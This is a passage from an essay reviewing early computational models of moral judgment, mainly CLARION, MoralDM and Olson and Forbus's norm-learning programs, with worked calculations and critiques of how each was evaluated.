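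*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) then compared a computational model of this theory with a model of the view, due mainly to Joshua Greene, that difficult moral judgments are a conflict between emotion and reason. Bretz and Sun concluded that the motivational model gives a more accurate account of human judgment. They say it explains the data that originally supported the conflict theory, along with a wider range of findings. They may be right, but this is hard to establish because a model with many motives can be adjusted to produce almost any pattern of answers.

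### Half symbolic, half neural

CLARION stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line. "Connectionist" refers to neural networks, so CLARION is only partly a symbolic program. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (Sun, 2024) describes its four subsystems. The table shows what each might do for someone on a footbridge who could push a man into the path of a runaway trolley to save five workers.

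| Subsystem | Task | On the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | Registers motives and holds the current goal | Concern for the workers, reluctance to break a social norm |
| Metacognitive | Selects goals and regulates the other subsystems | Adopts the goal of saving the five, or of not harming the man |
| Action-centered | Chooses actions | Push, or stand still |
| Non-action-centered | Stores facts and reasons with them | A large man could stop a trolley |

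Each subsystem has two levels. The top level contains explicit concepts and rules that people can read, such as a rule against killing. The bottom level consists of neural networks, which store implicit knowledge as numerical weights. Knowledge can move in both directions, since a person can practise a rule until it becomes automatic or work out the rule behind a habit.

*Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, a 2026 review, treats this second kind of learning as the fundamental difference between CLARION and ACT-R, a better-known architecture. It adds that CLARION has simulated fewer human behaviours than ACT-R.

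The basic motives, called drives, are at the bottom level of the motivational subsystem, and goals are at the top. Several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time. A researcher can therefore see which drives led to a decision and how strong they were. The drives do not provide a list of reasons like the ones Truth-Teller prints.

### From drives to a choice

*The CLARION Cognitive Architecture* (Wilson, Sun and Lynch, 2012) lists bodily drives, such as food, sleep and avoiding danger, and eleven more social ones: affiliation, dominance, achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (being like other people), fairness, honor, nurturance, conservation and curiosity. None is a drive to be moral, so a moral judgment has to come from some combination of these drives.

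The strength of a drive depends on the situation and the person:

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus is how relevant the situation is to the drive. The deficit is how sensitive the person is to that need. Each drive has a constant gain and baseline; Wilson and colleagues give 0.50 and 0.20 as example values for affiliation.

Each possible goal then receives support from the drives it would satisfy:

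goal strength = the sum, over all drives, of relevance × drive strength

Finally, the metacognitive subsystem selects a goal partly by chance. The probability of selecting goal g is

p(g) = exp(s(g)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ)

where s(g) is the strength of goal g and the sum in the denominator runs over all the goals j. The parameter τ, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. When it is low, the strongest goal nearly always wins.

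Applying CLARION's general equations to the trolley problem requires some invented numbers. Suppose that only two drives matter, nurturance (caring for others) and honor (following social norms and avoiding blame), and that each has a gain of 0.5, a baseline of 0.2 and a deficit of 0.8. The five workers are in equal danger in both versions, so the stimulus for nurturance is 1 in each. Pushing a man to his death is a flagrant breach of a norm, so its stimulus for honor is 1, while the stimulus for pulling a switch is 0.2. The temperature is 0.06.

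| Step | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of nurturance | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Strength of honor | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.60 |
| Goal of saving the five (0.9 × nurturance) | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Goal of not harming the one (0.2 × nurturance + 0.9 × honor) | 0.372 | 0.660 |
| Probability of acting to save the five | 94% | 12% |

These figures come close to the 90 and 10 percent in the study that Bucciarelli and colleagues describe. But this is very weak evidence for the theory, because the calculation uses 15 adjustable numbers (two gains, two baselines, two deficits, four stimulus values, four relevance values and the temperature) to match two percentages. Raising the temperature to 0.1 would change the results to 84 and 23 percent, and a modeller could find settings that produce almost any other pair.

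The most important number in the example is the honor stimulus for pushing, which is much higher than the one for pulling the switch. The example assumes this difference, and the equations do not explain it. A theory of the trolley problem is supposed to explain why people see pushing as the worse breach. In a full CLARION model, a neural network could learn the difference, but the modeller would still have to choose its training data.

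The equations do have two advantages over MoralDM's rules. First, they produce probabilities, which researchers can compare with the percentage of people who gave each answer, whereas MoralDM only has to match the majority. Second, they can represent differences between people. In the example, lowering a person's deficit for honor from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the chance of pushing from 12 to 92 percent. Researchers could test this kind of prediction by measuring people's motives with a questionnaire before showing them dilemmas.

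### The conflict between emotion and reason

Greene and colleagues laid the foundations of the rival theory in 2001. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) explain in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that, under this theory, a person who approves of the push has to overcome an emotional aversion to it. Greene's group compared this with the Stroop task, in which people find it hard to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. The group predicted that people would take longer to approve an act like the push.

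They also scanned participants' brains. Areas that researchers then associated with emotion were more active during "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge than during "impersonal" ones like the switch. Two other areas, which the group linked to non-emotional thinking, showed the opposite pattern.

A minimal model of this theory would need one number for the strength of reason and two for the strength of aversion, one for each dilemma. If reason has a strength of 0.540 in both dilemmas, and aversion has a strength of 0.372 for the switch and 0.660 for the push, the model reproduces the table's results of 94 and 12 percent with the same choice rule and temperature. It uses 4 numbers instead of 15, so the results on these two dilemmas are no basis for preferring the motivational model.

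Bretz and Sun's argument therefore depends mostly on their claim about a wider range of data. The extra motives are worth including only if they explain results that the simpler theory cannot.

Variations on the footbridge case could provide such results. In one, the man on the bridge has tied the five workers to the track himself, which would engage fairness. In another, a police officer orders the bystander to push, which would engage deference. A motivational theory predicts that the first change will matter most to people with a strong drive for fairness, and the second to people with a strong drive for deference. The conflict theory is compatible with either change weakening the aversion to pushing, but it does not predict whose aversion will weaken most.

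### Fitting a model and testing it

How persuasive a model's supporting data are depends on how the modellers used them, even when the data are wide-ranging. Wilson and colleagues describe in detail an earlier CLARION simulation that illustrates this. It modelled an experiment by Lambert and colleagues (2003), in which people saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. People who expected their answers to become public made more mistakes than those who answered in private.

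In the simulation, the prospect of an audience raised the honor drive, which represented anxiety. Greater anxiety made the agent rely less on its explicit rules for recognising objects and more on a neural network that contained the stereotype. The table compares two estimates: how often people were in control of their answer, and how likely they were to give the stereotyped answer when they were not in control.

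| Estimate | People, private | CLARION, private | People, public | CLARION, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, black face | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Control, white face | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Stereotyped answer, black face | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Stereotyped answer, white face | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The match is close, but the modellers had trained the network to reflect the estimate of stereotyping, so the lower half of the table shows mainly that the training worked. The upper half depends on a curve relating anxiety to control, and a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit two levels of control. The simulation shows that CLARION can represent a plausible explanation of the experiment. It would have tested that explanation if the modellers had fixed the curve first and then predicted how a new group would behave under a different amount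 of pressure.

The tutorial also leaves some doubt about the direction of the effect. In its general formula, reliance on the implicit level rises and then falls as the relevant drives get stronger. In its simulation, reliance on the explicit level follows a curve of the same shape. These predictions are opposite, since an agent that relies more on one level relies less on the other. For moral judgment, the formula would imply that moderate anxiety makes people follow their gut feelings, while the simulation would imply that it makes them follow their principles.

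*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) lists other CLARION models that researchers have checked against psychological data, including models of personality, coping with bullying at school and performing under pressure. As with LIDA, a modeller could take values from other tasks, such as the gain and baseline for honor from the work on pressure, and keep them fixed for the footbridge dilemma. Bretz and Sun's comparison needs similar care because a larger model should fit more data than a smaller one even if its theory is wrong. The fairest test would use dilemmas that researchers had not used to set up either model.

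### How a defender of the conflict theory could reply

The two theories are closer than the debate between them suggests. According to Sun, emotion in CLARION arises mainly from the activation of drives and the actions that seem possible. A defender of the conflict theory could therefore accept the whole list of motives as the source of the emotional reaction and hold that this reaction then conflicts with reason. CLARION also has separate implicit and explicit processes, and Sun presents it as a dual-process theory.

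Greene's theory generally links refusing to push with emotion and counting lives with reasoning. CLARION does not, because the rule against killing could be an explicit principle, while concern for the five could be an implicit drive to care for others. This seems more realistic to me, since people can feel strongly about the five workers too.

This flexibility also avoids a problem that Quinlan and Cohen find in research on the conflict theory. They argue that researchers infer the type of reasoning from the answer, which works only under three assumptions: people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes mistakes. If half of participants say they would pull the switch, half may have reasoned about consequences, or everyone may have answered at random. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that these experiments cannot show the theory to be false, because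 researchers take the assumptions for granted. CLARION's equations don't require any of the three. However, CLARION is also hard to refute, because it allows any motive to support any answer.

In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that dilemmas of this kind do not set a fast process against a slow one, and that the theory needs revision. But he maintains that studies of patients with brain damage provide strong evidence for distinct emotional and rational responses. The studies he cites include one in which damage to the prefrontal cortex made people more utilitarian, and another in which damage to the hippocampus made them more deontological. One would expect these opposite effects if two separate processes were competing.

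CLARION can fit these results only after the fact. In the footbridge example, setting the gain for honor to zero raises the chance of pushing to 98 percent, and reducing the gain for nurturance similarly would lower it. Predicting the results would require specifying in advance which brain damage affects which drive.

The defender could also describe the conflict without opposing emotion to reason. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) proposes that one system values actions directly, based on past experience, while the other works out an action's value from its expected results. Pushing people has usually ended badly for the person who did it, whereas pulling levers has not. This would explain why the push seems worse without assuming that it breaks a norm more flagrantly. Similarly, CLARION's bottom level can learn from experience how much each action is worth.

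*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* presents another rival model, in which people judge moral dilemmas by the same process they use for other decisions about value. The model includes neither the conflict nor the list of drives. It uses valuations to predict both what people choose and how long they take to choose it. Response times would be another useful test for CLARION, since two models that predict the same percentages may differ in their predictions about which answers people find difficult.

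### Language models as the implicit level

Sun's later work treats morality mostly as an application. The 2024 paper cites the moral model to support the claim that human-like motives would help to align AI systems with human values, but it reports no new simulation of moral judgment. Sun mainly proposes replacing CLARION's bottom-level networks with large language models. The models would supply intuitions, and explicit rules at the top level would prompt the models and then check, correct or overrule their output. Sun suggests that this design could extend to moral judgment, among other areas.

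In the footbridge case, a language model might supply the immediate sense that pushing is wrong, and a rule might then check whether the same objection applies to the switch case. Modellers would no longer have to set by hand how strongly each situation engages each drive. But the test would be harder to interpret, because the language model's training data probably includes many discussions of trolley problems, along with the percentages it is supposed to predict. Sun's division of labour is also out of date, since language models now carry out long chains of explicit reasoning themselves.

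## What counted as a correct moral answer

Bretz and Sun judged their CLARION model by how well it fitted people's answers to moral dilemmas. The other researchers used different standards, so a good score means something quite different from one program to another.

| Program | Standard | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Grades from five ethicists | Ethicists find the comparison sensible |
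| SIROCCO | The engineering board's citations | The program finds what the board thought relevant |
| MoralDM | The choice of most participants in an experiment | The program chooses as most of those people did |
| LIDA | None | Not applicable |
| CLARION | Fit to people's answers | The model reproduces the pattern of answers |

None of these standards measures whether an answer is morally right. Even the ethicists graded only the quality of Truth-Teller's comparisons, because the program gives no verdicts.

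### One answer, several marks

Suppose a program lets the food convoy continue to the first refugee camp, saving 100 people there but letting 1,000 die in the second. This is correct by MoralDM's standard because 63 percent of the original participants also refused to divert the trucks. In Dehghani's Iranian survey, however, 67 percent of respondents held the value sacred, and 79 percent of those diverted the convoy, which is at least 53 percent of all respondents. By the same standard, the program's answer would be wrong for the Iranian respondents.

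Judging programs by how well they fit response data gives a third result. A program that always refuses predicts a refusal rate of 100 percent, 37 points above the original participants' rate of 63 percent. A model that refused at random 63 percent of the time would match that rate exactly, but on any single run it would have a 37 percent chance of missing the majority's choice.

Ethicists would probably care more about the reasons. MoralDM justifies leaving the convoy alone by citing the deaths that this choice will cause, which would look wrong-headed even to an ethicist who agreed with the choice. SIROCCO's standard doesn't apply, since no professional board has ruled on the convoy. A utilitarian would mark the answer wrong because 900 more people die.

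The participants' choices would be much more useful to a psychologist trying to explain them than to a relief agency deciding where to send its trucks.

### Were the participants making a mistake?

MoralDM succeeds as a model of human judgment by reproducing omission bias and quantity insensitivity, which some psychologists, including Baron, regard as errors. In a 1990 study, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but causes some deaths. Many people were reluctant to vaccinate even if the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease. A child would presumably want the lower risk of dying, whatever the cause. A parent who refuses such a vaccine exposes the child to more danger in order to avoid causing the harm themselves.

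Quantity insensitivity is open to a similar criticism. If someone won't sacrifice 2 species of fish to save 20, or even 2,000, it is hard to see how the refusal expresses concern for species.

Bennis, Medin and Bartels defended moral rules in *The Costs and Benefits of Calculation and Moral Rules* (2010). They argued that adding up costs and benefits reliably gives the best result only in the narrow range of situations where people can anticipate the consequences unambiguously, and that elsewhere following a moral rule can lead to better consequences. Their argument judges rules by their consequences, as critics of rules do, so it doesn't depend on rules mattering for their own sake.

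In the convoy experiment, the numbers are certain because the experimenter says they are. A real convoy leader would hear about the second camp in a radio message that might be mistaken, and the road might be blocked. People in the first camp may also have turned down other help because they were expecting the trucks. A leader who always delivers food where it was promised might save more people over many trips than one who recalculates on the road, even if more people die on some trips because of the rule. Rules also make it harder for people to excuse what they want to do. The employee in the LIDA example who wants to copy Photoshop would do better with a firm rule than with weighing the pros and cons again.

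However, this defends a policy, and the participants were judging a single case with stipulated consequences. Those who refused either didn't believe the numbers, which is sensible but means they answered a different question, or applied a good rule outside the conditions that make it good. A critic can still call the second an error, though perhaps one that does little harm. The defence is also weaker for vaccines, whose risks researchers can often measure well.

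MoralDM can't help settle this because it can't represent doubt about the numbers. A better model would represent how reliable the information is. If people follow rules because calculation is risky, they should pay more attention to quantities as the consequences become more certain. If they refuse just as often when they fully believe the numbers, the claim that they are making a mistake looks stronger.

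### From what people judge to what they ought to judge

Even if everyone agreed about the convoy, a more general problem would remain. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that a moral conclusion doesn't follow from purely factual premises, and a record of people's judgments is a set of facts. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations and soon repeated racist messages. Tay had learned accurately how some people talk, but this gave no one a reason to talk that way.

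A defender of learning from people could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are. But that premise is itself a moral claim, and another survey couldn't justify it without raising the same problem.

Choosing better people to learn from doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people often act against their own moral beliefs without noticing, for example by favouring their own group or overlooking misconduct that benefits them. They also cite evidence that professional ethicists' judgments are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as anyone else's. The grades ethicists gave Truth-Teller are therefore weaker evidence of moral quality. Their written criticisms are less affected, because anyone can check whether the program ignored alternatives. The engineering board's job is to interpret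 a code for the profession. That authority makes its citations a sensible target for SIROCCO, but doesn't show that the code is right.

Kim and colleagues propose taking principles from moral philosophy and deriving from each one "test propositions" that must be true for a planned action to be ethical. Observation, including machine learning, then establishes whether they are true. For the convoy, a utilitarian principle might yield the proposition that no other available order would save more lives. Reports from the camps could help to check this, but a poll on whether people approve of the order could not.

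The proposal separates facts from principles, but someone still has to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues draw theirs from three traditions, which focus on whether everyone could act the same way, on respect for autonomy, and on utility. They refer readers to other work for the full defence. How the principles fit together also matters, because a principle of autonomy might well forbid an order that kills 100 people without their consent.

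### Can there be a moral benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of test items and a way to score the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system's decisions are ethically correct. Their main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car that matches the results makes the choices the average player would make, and those may not be ethically correct.

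They also object to using dilemmas as exam questions. Philosophers design dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories, so these cases deliberately have no right answer. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem while writing about abortion, and runaway trolleys were useful because readers had fewer fixed opinions about them.

An ethics benchmark also needs moral facts for the answers to match. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that this presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true independently of what anyone thinks. Many philosophers reject realism, including emotivists, who hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni claim only that researchers can't take realism for granted, not that it is false. They also argue that even if moral facts exist, no test can cover all the rare situations a system may encounter,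 and mistakes in those situations can be serious.

These are good reasons not to treat MoralDM's scores as a measure of its moral quality, but they don't quite show that a moral test is impossible. Test items needn't be dilemmas. Nearly every moral theory condemns a nurse who steals a patient's painkillers to sell and replaces them with water. If a program approved of this, the failure would be informative, even though passing would prove little. The point about rare situations also applies to driving tests, which are still worth having. Someone who rejects moral realism can test a program against a stated set of commitments, provided they say whose commitments these are. LaCroix and Luccioni similarly recommend talking about values rather than ethics and specifying whose values they are.

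### The owner's norms

Blass and Forbus argued in the supplement to their 2015 paper on MoralDM that a machine's moral decisions should follow its owner's norms. In their example, a self-driving car is approaching a one-lane bridge at speed when a small child runs out after a ball. The car can't stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. Blass and Forbus think two perfectly moral people might want different things here, and that their cars should act accordingly. One may think that a passenger shouldn't have to die for a child's carelessness, while the other would rather die than be partly responsible for the child's death. Blass and Forbus think the passengers should make this decision, not the engineers. They expect that in practice a manufacturer would just have the car brake hard, since this carries the least legal liability.

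They make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, who should not be able to program machines to pursue their own aims at other people's expense. The exception seems reasonable, but it requires a standard that doesn't come from the owner. Someone has to decide which norms are bad enough to disqualify a person, and people disagree about far more than crime. The owner's norms also affect the child on the bridge, who had no say in them.

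The issue did not arise in their own experiment, because they had written the right answer into each solved case. The program could apply those answers to new cases but could not check whether they were right.

### Learning norms from what people say

Taylor Olson, a doctoral student of Forbus's, later worked on how a program could learn norms from the people around it. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that people can teach in plain English. It stores each norm as a frame with slots for the behaviour, the context, how people evaluate the behaviour, and how common it is. "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" fill different slots, so the program doesn't treat an act as acceptable just because it is common.

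Olson and Forbus tested the program with 100 sentences that expressed norms and 135 that didn't. It recognised all 100, wrongly found a norm in 4 of the others, and correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. They state that they were testing whether its beliefs matched the teaching, not whether the beliefs were desirable. If a thief had taught it that stealing is obligatory, the answer "stealing is obligatory" would have counted as correct.

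A later theory, from Olson and Forbus's *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), deals with teachers who disagree or may not be sincere. In their example, a visitor goes to an island whose people are called the Flarps. Mary, an islander, whispers in the library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor gives Mary's statement a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus's only 0.3, because he is under pressure. The visitor arrives at these estimates by judging how often someone in each speaker's position would speak sincerely.

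The theory combines evidence using the Dempster–Shafer method, which can leave some weight uncommitted. If Mary's statement is 0.9 reliable, the remaining 0.1 supports no particular conclusion. The table shows the product of the weights for each combination.

| | Demarcus: shoes required (0.3) | Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary: shoes not required (0.9) | Contradiction (0.27) | Not required (0.63) |
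| Mary: uncommitted (0.1) | Required (0.03) | Unknown (0.07) |

The method discards the contradiction and divides the other weights by the 0.73 that remains. This gives 0.86 for "not required", 0.04 for "required" and 0.10 for "unknown". The support for "not required" is therefore between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on how much of the unknown weight belongs there. The average of these two limits is 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.9, so the visitor concludes that the Flarps don't think shoes are required.

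By the same formula, Mary's statement alone would have given an average of 0.95. One trusted speaker can thus determine what the method takes a whole island to believe, which seems much too easy. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the method attributes views to group members who haven't said anything, and that one person could flood it with repeated statements.

Olson and Forbus explain why learning people's beliefs requires different logic from working out what to do. Suppose a population believes that harming people is wrong, and war harms people. It doesn't follow that the population believes war is wrong, because people are often inconsistent. A program that describes their beliefs shouldn't infer that they think war is wrong, but a program that reasons from its own principle against harm should conclude that it is. Olson and Forbus therefore warn against using the theory to guide an AI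 system's actions without explicit moral guardrails.

### Axioms that resist bad teaching

The guardrails come from an earlier paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023), which gave a program a few moral axioms that teaching cannot change. One is that harming an agent is impermissible. The program's general knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so it derives that kicking a dog is impermissible. It keeps this conclusion however many people tell it that kicking dogs is good. If it can't derive an answer from the axioms, it adopts what people have taught it.

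The test came from research on moral development, in which psychologists ask people whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it. People tend to say that hitting someone would still be wrong, but that breaking a convention, such as a rule about how to address a teacher, would be fine. Olson and Forbus used 109 different situations from such studies to create an "Inverted World", where they taught the reverse of every verdict, such as that people should hit each other and eat with their fingers. To score well, a program had to reject the inverted moral norms but accept the inverted conventions.

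| Situations | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral, based on an obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventional | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The zeros were inevitable, since a program without axioms accepts whatever people teach it. The 27 correct answers are more impressive because the program had to connect each particular act with a very general axiom, and it cited the right axiom in 25 of them. But the researchers helped the program by choosing the label that fitted their axioms where earlier studies disagreed about whether a situation was moral or conventional. The dissertation *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) also reports adding 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's knowledge, including a rule that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. Testing the program on situations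 collected after these additions would better show how far the protection extends.

The program's one error on conventions was to class talking back to a teacher as harm. The answer counted as wrong because the item's label was "conventional", though some teachers would also class it as harm.

The program's failures on obligations have a logical cause. A prohibition applies to every more specific version of an act, so a ban on harming covers acts such as kicking and poisoning. An obligation instead implies more general obligations. If you must help an injured person, then you must help someone, but a duty to help someone doesn't imply that you must help that injured person. The program therefore can't reject the teaching that you should not help someone who is injured.

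Olson and Forbus don't discuss the awkward consequence this has for the convoy. Once the program has the information that diverting the trucks will kill 100 people, the axiom against harm forbids the order, and the axiom about helping doesn't require it to save the 1,000. The program would therefore leave the convoy alone, as omission bias would predict, although nobody fitted it to experimental participants' answers.

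Olson and Forbus discuss a surgeon who must cut a patient to cure them. Their rules can imply both that the surgeon must cause harm and that causing harm is forbidden. They consider such contradictions useful because they reveal moral dilemmas, and suggest resolving them by comparing degrees of harm, as MoralDM was designed to do. Such comparisons reopen the dispute about whether, and when, the number of people affected should count.

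### Who writes the axioms?

Olson supports the use of axioms with a story from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes anything his friends tell him, so when they joke that the moon is made of cheese, he believes it. Even if the moon were made of cheese, Joe wouldn't know it, because he would have believed his friends either way. A program that learns its norms only from people is in the same position, because it would believe bad teachers as readily as good ones. A program with an axiom against harm and the knowledge that drunk driving causes harm would condemn drunk driving whoever its teachers were.

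Olson openly assumes that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni accuse researchers of making this assumption without noticing. Dehghani's MoralDM instead had different sacred values for different cultures, and Blass and Forbus wanted machines to follow their owners.

Olson raises the objection that a person writes the axioms and the program would use bad axioms in the same way, so it seems no better off than Joe. Olson replies that the axioms are few and abstract, and so depend less on the outlook of one society. The people who write them should also choose them as if they didn't know their own place in society, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Olson is not sure that this fully answers the objection.

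Even a short, abstract list of axioms involves contested choices. The 2023 paper lists five axioms, while the dissertation lists seven, including unconditional bans on lying and on breaking an agreement. In one of Truth-Teller's dilemmas, a murderer asks Josh where his ex-wife lives. The ban on lying would forbid Josh to send him to the wrong address, and most people would consider that prohibition a terrible mistake. The Inverted World test doesn't detect the problem, since the scores in the two publications are the same. Abstract axioms also leave much to be decided by supposedly factual rules, such as those defining harm or discrimination.

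The objection therefore now applies to the people who choose the axioms. This is still an improvement in one respect, because anyone can read seven axioms and argue about them, whereas nobody can vet everyone who will ever talk to a machine. But Olson lists excessive strictness and the program's inability to criticise its own axioms among the problems still to solve, and each makes the other worse. Fixed axioms stop trolls from teaching the program that murder is fine, but they also stop sensible people from teaching it that Josh may lie.

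## Why the programs stopped growing

Olson and Forbus worked in the laboratory that had produced MoralDM, but they built new programs instead of enlarging the old one. The other models have similar histories. Their makers published a few papers, tried the program on few cases or none, and moved on to other work.

The likely explanations are the effort of encoding stories, the need for new rules, small and separate tests, changes in psychology, and the loss of people and money as models trained on text took over. The evidence suggests that encoding kept the case libraries small, and that researchers had little to gain from enlarging them without shared tests. Models trained on text arrived too late to have stopped the programs, but they help explain why few people have restarted them.

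### What became of each program

| Program | Last known version for moral problems | Largest known case library | Later life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | 1995 | Size not published | Led to SIROCCO |
| SIROCCO | 2003 | At least 64 cases | ProEthica builds on its approach |
| MoralDM | 2015 | 11 cases | Its methods of analogy moved to law |
| LIDA | 2015 (CareBot) | None | The architecture developed further, mostly outside ethics |
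| CLARION | 2018 | None | Sun proposed adding language models |

SIROCCO did grow for a while. In 1999 only its quick search was running. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of programs that make or support moral decisions, describes a 2003 version that takes in a new case, searches the library, and suggests provisions of the code and earlier cases. McLaren had evidently completed the missing steps by then.

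MoralDM's library of solved dilemmas shrank from 11 in the larger of the 2008 tests to at most seven in 2015. In 2016, Blass planned a new version that would learn from many stories. *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence* (Blass, 2018) described a research programme that had turned to legal reasoning.

There is little sign that anyone outside the original groups used the programs, apart from the volunteers who encoded cases for SIROCCO. The programs would have been difficult to obtain. Tolmeijer et al. found no links to code in the publications they surveyed on Truth-Teller, SIROCCO, MoralDM and LIDA. Their survey does not cover CLARION.

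Neuroscience News' *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy*, a reprint of a 2016 Northwestern University announcement, reports that Forbus's team was releasing the source code of the Structure-Mapping Engine, an important component of MoralDM that matches cases. The release included 5,000 examples, some of them comparisons from moral decision making. Other researchers could therefore reuse this component, but not MoralDM's rules or its list of sacred values.

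### The cost of encoding

Encoding stories for MoralDM remained slow throughout its development. In 2008, Dehghani and colleagues considered automatic understanding of unrestricted English beyond the state of the art, so an experimenter had to help with each story. In 2015, Blass and Forbus still had to correct the results by hand, for example by telling the program that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. Blass was still adding moral vocabulary to the language system in 2016.

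Other groups had the same difficulty. Tolmeijer et al. found that only 27 percent of the implementations they surveyed processed their input automatically. SIROCCO had an unusually good supply of material, because the engineering board publishes its opinions and volunteers helped to encode them. Even so, the 64 cases it had in 1999 are only about a tenth of the more than 650 opinions the board has now issued.

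Stories also leave out everyday knowledge that someone has to supply. Blass contrasts "Jim threw rocks at Bob" with "Jim threw crumpled paper at Bob". The two sentences have the same structure, so a program needs information about what rocks do to people to classify only the first as an assault. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) argue in *Reasoning with Legal Cases* that drawing analogies between the real-world details of legal cases requires a comprehensive common-sense ontology, a formal account of everyday things and how they relate. They expected that programs would probably never be able to draw such analogies in novel situations. That prediction looks much less safe now that language models routinely supply this kind of knowledge.

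Later work by Forbus's group suggests that encoding is not the whole explanation. *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset*, by Blass and Forbus, presents court cases about assault, battery, trespass and self-defence that software translated into predicate calculus. In Blass's 2023 dissertation, the language system produced every formal description of the facts, although it worked from simplified versions of the courts' English. The group could presumably have translated a large collection of moral stories in the same way, but it did not revive MoralDM.

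The program also depended on justifications, which translation would not have supplied. In the 2015 test, Blass and Forbus gave it a justification as well as an answer for each solved dilemma. Ordinary stories rarely contain justifications, and the machine-translated court cases had none. Seven stories with justifications might have helped MoralDM more than 500 translated stories without them.

Language models now allow a better test of whether encoding was the main obstacle. If it was, new versions of these programs should be able to grow. Rauch and Weber's ProEthica extracts more than 130 items from a single engineering opinion, so 650 opinions would produce about 84,500 items. One reviewer could check them in about six working weeks at ten seconds each, or about 35 weeks at a minute each. Even the longer review is within the means of a small research project.

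ProEthica comes closest to a direct revival. No comparable successor to Truth-Teller or MoralDM has become well known, although a small project would be easy to miss. Case-based reasoning itself has attracted new interest. The *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) considers how agents built on language models could use stored cases. Its references include Jonsen and Toulmin's history of casuistry, alongside work on health, education, product design and recommender systems.

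Easier encoding has not been enough to revive MoralDM, but this mostly shows that few people have tried. A direct test would have a language model encode several hundred dilemmas with known majority answers, leaving out the justifications, and then run the released matching engine on libraries of different sizes. If accuracy kept rising as the library grew, encoding was probably the main obstacle. If it leveled off after a few dozen cases, the way the program uses its cases was also a problem.

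### A new rule for each new case

MoralDM's rules gave no answer to four of Ritov and Baron's 12 dilemmas. Dehghani and colleagues explained that these dilemmas had unusual structure or content and needed special rules. They did not want to add them, partly because they thought doing so was cognitively implausible. People don't seem to have a separate rule for every unusual situation, so a program that does would model them poorly even if its answers were right.

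The number of rules can also grow quickly. Blass argued in 2016 that a program relying on explicit moral rules would need one for every trade-off, or it would freeze whenever two obligations conflicted. Dehghani's dissertation lists ten sacred values, which make 45 pairs that could conflict. Twenty values would make 190. Each pair might need further rules for the number of victims, or for whether someone causes the harm or only allows it.

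Analogy was supposed to make most of these rules unnecessary, but by 2015 the analogy module needed its own rules to identify the morally relevant features of each dilemma. Blass and Forbus hoped that a program could learn to recognise these features by generalising from cases, but left this for future work.

Default rules could have reduced the burden in another way. Blass mentions a model, developed with Ian Horswill, that gave virtual characters social norms in defeasible logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. A character might follow the rule "don't lie" until a rule about sparing someone's feelings takes priority. A programmer can add an exception by writing one new rule, without changing the old one. However, the programmer still has to decide which rule is stronger, and this is where people disagree.

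This explanation fits MoralDM much better than the other programs. SIROCCO took its guidance from the board's decisions, so nobody had to write a new moral rule for each case, and its vocabulary had almost stopped growing by 1999. LIDA would have learned many of its rules from experience, but neither program became a large working system for moral problems.

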